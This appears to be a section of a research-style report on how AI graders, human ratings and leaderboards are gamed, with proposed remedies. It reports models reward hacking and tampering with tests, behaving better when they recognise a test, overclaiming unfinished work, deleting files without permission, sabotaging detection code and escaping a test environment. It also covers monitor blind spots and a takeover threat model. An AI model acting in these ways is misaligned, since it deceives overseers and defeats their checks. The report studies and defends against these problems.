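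OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on another chatbot product, helps explain why clicks work better in assessment than in training. Its developers trained a model to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up. In a small study, its predictions ranked chatbot versions much as the team's main reward model did. But users often click at the end of a conversation, when chatbots tend to thank them or wish them good night, so the model came to give flattery higher scores. Users also tend not to give a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, so it scored long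 answers above asking what the user meant. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning but kept them as an extra score for choosing among candidate answers.

### Choosing the best of many versions on Arena

Developers can also game human ratings in assessment. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on Arena differed from the one that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 contests, updated its policies and said it would add the downloadable version.

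*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the launch. The conference version adds that the variant Meta then made public ranked second.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because one of them will probably get lucky. If random error in the ratings follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of $n$ equal variants will, on average, score this many points above its true rating:

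$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from it falls below $z$. An error of 10 points is about what we would expect after 1,200 votes between evenly matched models, which gives:

| Equal variants tested | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
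| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes arrive. More votes do reduce the effect. If a variant gained 15 points by luck in its first 1,200 votes and then collected another 10,800, the original votes would make up a tenth of the total, and the advantage would drop to about 1.5 points. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

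But fresh votes remove only the luck. Variants also differ in how much voters like them, so a developer who tests many can find the one voters like most. If the variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer of ten will beat the average by about 22 points, half of it luck and half a real advantage with voters. Arena considers this selection useful because it helps developers identify their best models, which is reasonable when votes reflect quality. When voters reward flattery or overlook errors, however, the developer may be selecting for flattery or for errors that voters miss.

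*The Leaderboard Illusion* also criticizes unequal access to data. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In one experiment, training with more Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena responded that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the data would improve a model's rating with human voters. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants.

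Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena depends on its reputation for fairness. Whatever each side's motives, the critics' most useful proposals are for Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Publishing all the scores would let readers see how much selection lay behind the best one.

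### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A close ranking can change without anyone trying to manipulate it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes that most affected the order of the leading models, removed them and recalculated the ranking. On Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two votes in every 50,000, changed which model ranked first.

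This is a worst case, because the researchers chose to remove the votes that most affected the ranking. Removing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the order. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, so a site could list them as sharing first place. It doesn't suggest that Arena is poor at distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

MT-Bench rankings were more robust, probably because the benchmark used expert raters and carefully written questions. Rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile as those based on public votes, so replacing the voters with an AI judge wouldn't solve the problem.

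Deliberate cheating is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that a few hundred fake votes could change Arena's top rankings, and that attackers could recognise models from their answers even though the site hides their names.

### Collecting fresh ratings

Fresh ratings can correct a reward model during training, as they did for Christiano and colleagues' Pong program. Collecting more ratings before training also helps, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

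$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the original model therefore helps only until $K$ reaches about $\ln M$. Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises $\ln M$ from 12.6 to 14.9, so ten times as many ratings allow only about 9% more improvement.

Their theory assumes the developer chooses which answers to compare in advance. Ratings collected during training may be more useful, because the developer can concentrate them on the kinds of answer the model has begun to overproduce.

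Neither approach helps if raters make the same mistake every time. In Wen and colleagues' study, people accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, so fresh ratings under the same conditions would have reinforced misleading answers. Such raters need more time or better evidence, such as the bug reports from OpenAI's code critics.

### Separating style from content

An assessor can estimate the effect of style and subtract it, much as Arena corrects for voters' preference for the left-hand answer. For length, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

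$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\gamma(\ell_A-\ell_B))}}$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the answers' lengths and $\gamma$ is the advantage of each extra unit. Suppose that, between equally good models, an answer that is 100 words longer wins 60% of the time. That is worth 70 rating points. A model that leads by 100 points and always writes 100 words more than its rival would then lead by only 30 after the correction. Further terms can account for headings, lists and bold text.

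Style and content often go together. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of what people asked, correcting for style also removes credit for the content. Arena, which offers such a correction, called style control, says that rewarding style isn't necessarily wrong, since formatting helps people read an answer. The bigger worry is that good presentation may hide errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that deleting training comparisons in which formatting might have influenced the rater discards a lot of data, weakens the reward model and doesn't fully remove the bias. They also noticed smaller biases in a dataset whose AI judge had scored honesty, accuracy and other qualities separately before choosing an overall winner. Human raters might benefit from the same procedure, because separate questions make it harder for an attractive layout to determine the whole rating.

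### Arena's factuality adjustment

The factuality ranking that Arena launched in July 2026 measures errors directly instead of assuming that polished answers contain more of them. Arena fits one set of ratings to both the votes and the results of its factual contests by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{votes}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small technical term that keeps the ratings stable. The default weight $w$ is 25%. Arena says this makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first, but that seems too strong. With only two models, the combined result is roughly a weighted average. A model that wins 60% of votes but only 45% of factual contests averages 56%, so its lead shrinks from 70 points to 44. It would have to lose more than 80% of the factual contests to fall behind. On a crowded leaderboard, where only a few points may separate the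 top models, the adjustment could still decide first place.

The new ranking does show something that votes alone would miss. By July 2026, nearly all developers' newer models were doing better with voters, but only OpenAI's leading models had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's leading models had stayed about the same for a year.

Its influence on developers may be limited, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors have to switch it on. It also covers only claims that someone could check online, and about a quarter of ordinary chat contests contain no such claims. It may therefore miss flattery, such as an answer that praises a user's terrible business plan without making a false claim.

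### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction aimed at sycophancy itself. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda A(x,y)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. In the simple case above, where agreeing answers earned 0.2 more than corrections, setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at its original 30%. The researchers proved that the right penalty for each prompt produces the smallest change to the trained model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, that stops agreement from increasing. Applying one penalty to all such prompts is more practical, but keeps agreement from rising only on average.

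They haven't tested how the method affects a model's other abilities, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. This is difficult because users often only imply their views, and a model can seem neutral while accepting a false premise. Training against an unreliable detector would give the model another flawed score to exploit. Even a perfect detector would only keep agreement at its starting level, so the sycophancy that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models would remain.

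### Testing for sycophancy before release

The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised would help only if they resembled the conversations in which the problem appears. A common test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user suggests a wrong one. Yao and colleagues point out that this confuses a suggestion's effect on a model with the model's initial confidence. Suppose one model favours the right answer by 5 points in log-odds and another by 1. If a user's suggestion moves both 2 points towards the wrong answer, only the second model changes its answer, although the suggestion affected them equally. The first model's confidence would also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

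The timing of the suggestion matters too. When users included "I think the answer is X" in the original question, post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When the user said it after the model had answered, the range was 61–100%. Several models gave up their most confident answers almost as readily as their least confident ones. A test that asks only one question at a time would miss most of this. (These were mostly small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the rates for current leading models may be very different.)

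Even a good general test can miss behaviour that a model shows only with certain users. The manipulative models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without making the models much less harmful in the therapy chats. The researchers exposed the behaviour by comparing a model's advice in two almost identical conversations, one with a gullible user and one with an independent user. Developers could run such paired tests before release, with the kinds of users and requests that the training feedback came from.

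## How automated graders are gamed, and the remedies

A model can get a high score from an automated grader without doing good work. It can pass a mechanical check, such as a unit test, without solving the underlying problem, or write whatever an AI judge tends to overrate. It can also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, which misleads human and automated graders alike.

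Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to the information a score leaves out. Any score gives many different answers the same value, and training then favours whichever of them is easiest for the model to produce.

### Passing a test without solving the task

A coding agent works on a computer that may also hold the tests, the scoring program or the answers. It may be able to change the tests, find a stored answer, or write code that handles only the cases the tests cover. A grading program that checks only the result gives full marks for any of these.

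Reinforcement learning rewards such shortcuts most strongly on problems the model can't solve. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, 15 honest attempts fail, and one attempt cheats and passes. Under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the cheating attempt's advantage is

$$A=\frac{1-1/16}{0.242}\approx 3.87$$

If half the attempts had passed, a cheating attempt would have had an advantage of only 1.00, the same as an honest pass. To keep a model learning, developers have to give it progressively harder problems, and each one may reinforce a cheat far more strongly than usual.

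METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gave some of the first detailed measurements of how often models cheat in June 2025. An early version of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, and on one task it cheated every time. The model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have made flaws easier to find. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software, so the visible scoring program may not explain the whole gap.

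o3 usually understood what the user wanted. After it cheated on one task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people it had paid to do its tasks, even though they earned more for higher scores.

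Newer models also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating if the action went beyond the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

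A model can also invalidate a score without tampering with the tests. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up the fix that the project adopted a year later. An agent with internet access might find that fix, and its score would then be weak evidence of whether it can fix bugs.

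### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The best current comparison of models comes from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

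| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Some developers have evidently found ways to make cheating rare on tasks like these. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5.

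Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company publishes results for each model and environment but withholds the test items to keep them out of training data. Outsiders can therefore check its calculations more easily than its choice of scenarios.

### Exploiting an AI judge

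A model can raise its score by exploiting AI judges' known biases, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted answers. Judges can also have weaknesses that are harder to predict. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question in three popular tests. They designed it to confuse the judge, a version of GPT-4, and it contained nothing relevant to any question. The reply won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 83.0% on Arena-Hard, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

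People designed that reply, and the judge dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find such a trick by itself. But a model can find one during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which an AI judge compared a model's answers with reference solutions. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only short phrases of the kind that normally introduce a solution, which the judge often marked as correct. In further tests, many judges had the same weakness, and some accepted even a single punctuation mark.

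The researchers then trained a new judge on data that included 20,000 such openings, all labelled as wrong, and it almost never accepted empty answers. This repair is effective and takes little effort, but a developer has to notice each weakness first. That is easy when the answers are empty and much harder when they are plausible essays with a slight, consistent slant towards what the judge scores highly.

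### Recognising a test

The more often a model recognises the tests in an audit such as Anthropic's Petri, the more the result can mislead. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $r_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. The test then measures

$$r_{\text{test}}=a\,r_1+(1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.6%. If nothing in real use looks like a test, its true rate there is 10%. An otherwise identical model that recognises 90% of tests would score 1.9%, although it would misbehave just as often in real use.

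Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained o3 to reason about written principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that a lack of awareness increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

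More realistic tests help, but more capable models will probably also be better at spotting artificial situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes this as a limit of prepared tests. The company also monitors its models during training and internal use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke failures. Monitoring real use is the most useful of these methods for this problem, because there is no test for the model to recognise.

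### When cheating in training leads to worse behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can also begin to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that no score had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developer's aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

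Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who looked only at conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers had told the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating was possible, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training produces such a model. It does show that a flawed test can cause harm well beyond the task it scores. Faisal reports that Anthropic published a similar result in August 2026.

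Training might also teach a model to pursue the score itself. This is hard to detect because the grader normally favors the same behavior that users want. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. The run included no safety training, which released models do get, so the result shows the effect of reinforcement learning on this model with nothing to counteract it. One run of one model also can't establish how general the effect is.

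In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why traits like this spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them. A simplified calculation shows the logic. Suppose a strategy's odds double for every 1,000 attempts on which it could pay off, and a developer can afford 10,000 attempts:

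| Number of tasks in training | Attempts per task | Growth in the odds of a trick that works on one task | Growth in the odds of a strategy that works on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 20 | 500 | 1.4-fold | 1,024-fold |

Varied training leaves little time for a model to develop any single trick, but it doesn't slow down the learning of a general strategy. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, but so is doing what the user asked, so variety isn't harmful in itself. The two strategies earn the same reward wherever the grader is accurate, but working out what it rewards earns more wherever it has a flaw. Adding 20 sound tasks should therefore be much safer than adding 20 careless ones, though experiments on large training runs would have to confirm this prediction. Variety helped in one case studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where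 making the RLHF safety training more diverse reduced the broader misbehaviour.

### When agents copy one another

Cheating can also spread without further training, because agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

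| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, and told that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Had seen a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Had seen a cheat that an AI reviewer rejected | 34% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| New problem and empty record, after seeing only an empty record earlier | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
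| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

Rejecting a cheat offered little protection, because the cheat stayed in the record where other agents could read it. When Vaid changed only the cheat's label, most agents still copied it when it was marked as rejected. Developers who run agents in teams should probably remove rejected cheats from shared records as well as mark them.

But agents don't copy every bad example they see. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on it 200 times. The agent never copied the hack and never removed it either. With no cases in 200 runs, the true rate of copying in that project is very likely below 1.5%. Mawer concludes that a team's rules for accepting work are a greater danger than the code its agents read. That fits Vaid's first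 result, where a third of agents cheated when told that passing the visible tests was enough. But Mawer tested only one agent on one project, and other models may differ as much as they do on Gray Swan's test.

In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Agents also escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

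### Claiming that unfinished work is done

People usually learn what an agent did from its final report. If users or AI judges score that report, an agent can score well by claiming to have finished. In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 agent sessions with real users. Behaviour improved from one generation of models to the next, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not.

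Arena listed Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs on Gray Swan's test. Both results could be right, because many everyday requests offer no easy way to cheat, while Gray Swan looks for situations that do. A model can therefore behave well in most sessions and badly when a shortcut is available. A buyer who wants an agent for routine work might give more weight to Arena's index, but Gray Swan's test is more relevant to a developer choosing a model that will work unsupervised and be scored automatically.

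For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research group Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and its own use of coding agents. In the public data, agents severely misrepresented their success in 1.8% of sessions and severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. If sessions are independent, a programmer has about a 60% chance of encountering at least one severe misrepresentation in 50 sessions.

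Transluce used AI judges to produce these labels, in several steps:

1. Researchers described each behaviour, and a Claude model expanded the description into a detailed rubric, which they reviewed and rewrote where necessary.
2. They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked the severe cases by hand and revised it.
3. Claude Opus 5 applied the rubric to each session. It compared what the agent told the user with what the session's record showed, such as whether the agent had run the tests.
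4. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each severe case, made the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

The procedure is designed mainly to avoid false accusations, so it may miss some real cases. It can't rank models fairly because each model worked on different projects for different users.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) found much higher rates with a simpler measure. Twelve models had to review sets of files, and the study recorded which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, they left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

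The 55% and 1.8% figures are compatible because Tosato counted every misleading report on a tedious task that agents often cut short, whereas Transluce counted only severe cases across ordinary programming. Users' complaints are a poor guide to either rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier labelled only 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. The most common specific complaint by far was that an agent did more than the user wanted, which is much easier to notice than a check that never happened.

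### Hidden tests and repaired environments

Hiding the tests is the simplest defence, since a model can't edit tests it can't access. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests for existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions, so that any solution that passed had to violate the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero. But honest programmers also use tests to find their mistakes, so hiding all the tests can make good work harder.

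Hidden tests protect assessment better than they protect training, because a model being assessed usually gets no feedback from them. Training rewards attempts that pass, so over thousands of attempts the model can learn what the tests tend to check and what they miss.

Developers can also repair the flaw that made cheating possible. METR proposes using a monitor to find cheats and then fixing the scoring program, instead of punishing the model. Punishing the cheating a monitor catches favours undetected cheating as well as honest work, so training can teach the model to hide its cheating. A repair removes the reward for that exploit even if the monitor would miss it next time. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that stopping their model from cheating during training also prevented the broader misbehaviour, so repairs can prevent wider harm too.

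Repairs address only known flaws. To assess agents, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately adds loopholes to command-line tasks. Because the designer knows where each loophole is, a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, without an AI judge or a person reading the record. The paper also tests whether warnings about cheating prevent exploits that the warnings don't describe. This is harder and more useful than testing against listed exploits, because a developer who could list every exploit could fix them all.

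### Several independent graders

A cheat that fools one grader may not fool another. If three graders each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.1%. Even that could be too many for training, because in a run with 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's, up to about 5,300 bad answers could get past all three.

Combining several graders helps less than it might seem to, because their mistakes aren't independent. Suppose three graders each accept 10% of bad answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their mistakes were independent, 0.1% of bad answers would pass. If half of each grader's mistakes come from a weakness that all three share, at least 5% pass, which is 50 times as many. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate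 it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Groups worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in later training.

Those experiments used reward models, but the reasoning applies equally to AI judges trained on similar text. The best combination probably uses graders that work in different ways, such as hidden tests, a judge that reads the code, and a record of which files the agent changed. A convincing explanation might raise the scores from several AI judges at once, but it won't change the results of the hidden tests.

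### Reading the record of what an agent did

A result can look the same whether an agent earned it or cheated, but the agent's actions and written reasoning often reveal the difference. People can't read every record, so AI monitors do most of the reading. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only about 40% of their warnings were right.

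False alarms become a bigger problem as cheating becomes rarer. Let $c$ be the share of sessions with cheating, $s$ the share of those that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{cs}{cs+(1-c)f}$$

A monitor might catch 98% of sessions that involve cheating ($s$) and wrongly flag 5% of those that don't ($f$). If 30% of sessions involve cheating, roughly o3's rate on RE-Bench, 89% of the monitor's warnings would be correct. If only 2% of sessions involve cheating, 29% of the warnings would be correct, and reviewers of 10,000 sessions would have to sort through 490 false alarms to find 196 real cases. If a second judge like Transluce's dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real cases, reviewers would see 49 false alarms and about 186 real cases.

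Monitors also miss some cheats, and comparing two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many. METR searched one set of runs both by inspecting unusually high scores and by using an AI monitor. The first method found three cheats, the monitor found four, and two were the same. If the methods find cheats independently, the likely total is $3\times4/2=6$, one more than the five they found together. These numbers are tiny, but the same calculation would be informative on a larger set. AISI describes its own counts as lower bounds because monitors can miss cheats.

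METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to deceive someone. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This gives some reason for optimism, but the list can only include incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that successfully hid its actions wouldn't appear on it.

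Reading records is safer for assessing a model than for producing training rewards. In an assessment, a developer can discard a score that came from cheating, as METR does with its own results.

### Changing how training presents the task

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training, with one line in each task's instructions, that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model cheated in more than 99% of cases.

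The researchers' explanation is that a model learns what an action implies as well as the action itself. In its pretraining text, people who cheat often do other bad things too. If training rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, the model may come to act like someone who breaks rules generally. Cheating that the instructions allow is just part of the job, much as lying is part of some card games and doesn't make the players dishonest elsewhere.

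The method, called inoculation prompting, limits the damage from cheating but doesn't prevent the cheating, so it can't replace hidden tests or repaired environments. It is most useful as a backup for flaws that developers haven't found. Anthropic said it had begun using the method in training Claude. The experiment measured one kind of cheating, on coding tasks chosen for their known flaws. It is less clear how well the method works when a model exploits an AI judge, since the model may write text that the judge scores highly without doing anything that the instructions could describe as cheating.

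## Judging work beyond the judge's ability

To repair a grader, people first have to notice that it gave good marks to bad work. They can usually do this today if they have enough time, or an AI critic to point out faults. It becomes harder as models take on work that their judges couldn't do themselves, and the judges may then give high scores to whatever looks right to them.

### Cotra's argument

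The best-known version of this worry comes from Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains one powerful model on many kinds of task, from software to novels to forecasting, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

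1. To do well at such varied work, the model has to learn a great deal about the world, including how people judge its output.
2. Raters make mistakes, so the answer they would score highest is sometimes not the honest one.
3. A model that does whatever earns the best rating therefore scores higher than one that is always honest, and training favours it. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Developers can correct the mistakes they notice, but not the ones they miss.
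4. Such a model behaves well while people are able to correct it. Once they no longer can, it may get more of what it wants by taking control.

Cotra considers a takeover the most likely outcome, though not certain, if developers take no specific measures against it. The fourth step assumes much more than the others, because a model could learn to flatter its raters without forming any long-term plan. The second and third steps are enough to make ratings unreliable.

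A small calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose a model really completes a share $s$ of its tasks, and its grader notices bad work with probability $d$. If the model admits its failures, it gets credit for $s$ of the tasks. If it presents them as successes, it gets credit for

$$s+(1-s)(1-d)$$

| Tasks | Really completed ($s$) | Bad work noticed ($d$) | Score if it admits failures | Score if it hides them |
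|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Beyond the grader | 30% | 10% | 30% | 93% |

Hiding failures barely raises a model's score on easy tasks. But a model that hides its failures gets its highest score on the hardest tasks, even though its work is worst there.

Developers could penalise bad work when the grader catches it. If the grader notices a fraction $d$ of bad work and the penalty is $c$ times the reward for a success, admitting failure has a higher expected reward than submitting bad work when $c>(1-d)/d$. The penalty must exceed one-ninth of the reward if the grader notices 90% of bad work, and nine times the reward if it notices only 10%. A penalty that large would also punish honest work that the grader wrongly rejects, so the model might learn to avoid difficult tasks.

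### Do automated graders escape the problem?

Cotra didn't think so. The essay's *Appendices* make the same prediction for training on "a variety of human feedback and automated rewards", even if developers test for bad behaviour and retrain the model to remove it. The calculation above applies equally to a human judge, a program or an AI judge. The important question is whether $d$ falls as the model improves.

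An AI judge's accuracy can fall quickly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. As training continued, the judge approved more solutions and became worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones, and the stronger model's accuracy began to fall.

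Rewards based on real consequences depend less on anyone's understanding of the work, but they may arrive too late to be useful. Comparing an answer with a known solution works only if that solution is correct. A formal proof checker applies the same standard to proofs from every model.

### Arena's tied text scores

Arena's rankings may already show voters failing to notice improvements in models. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,503 points each for text in the week of 16–22 November 2026. The margin of error was 3 points for Opus 4.6, which had 84,188 votes, and 9 points for Fable 5.2, which had 5,216. These scores and margins imply that Fable 5.2 would win about 49–51% of comparisons with Opus 4.6.

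Fable 5.2 came first in the other two rankings that week:

| Ranking | Fable 5.2 | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7th, 1,503 points | 26 points from 1st to 10th, or a 54% win rate |
| Web development | 1st, 1,824 points | 81 points from 1st to 10th, or a 61% win rate |
| Agents | 1st, net improvement of 27.4% | 2nd place had 19.1% |

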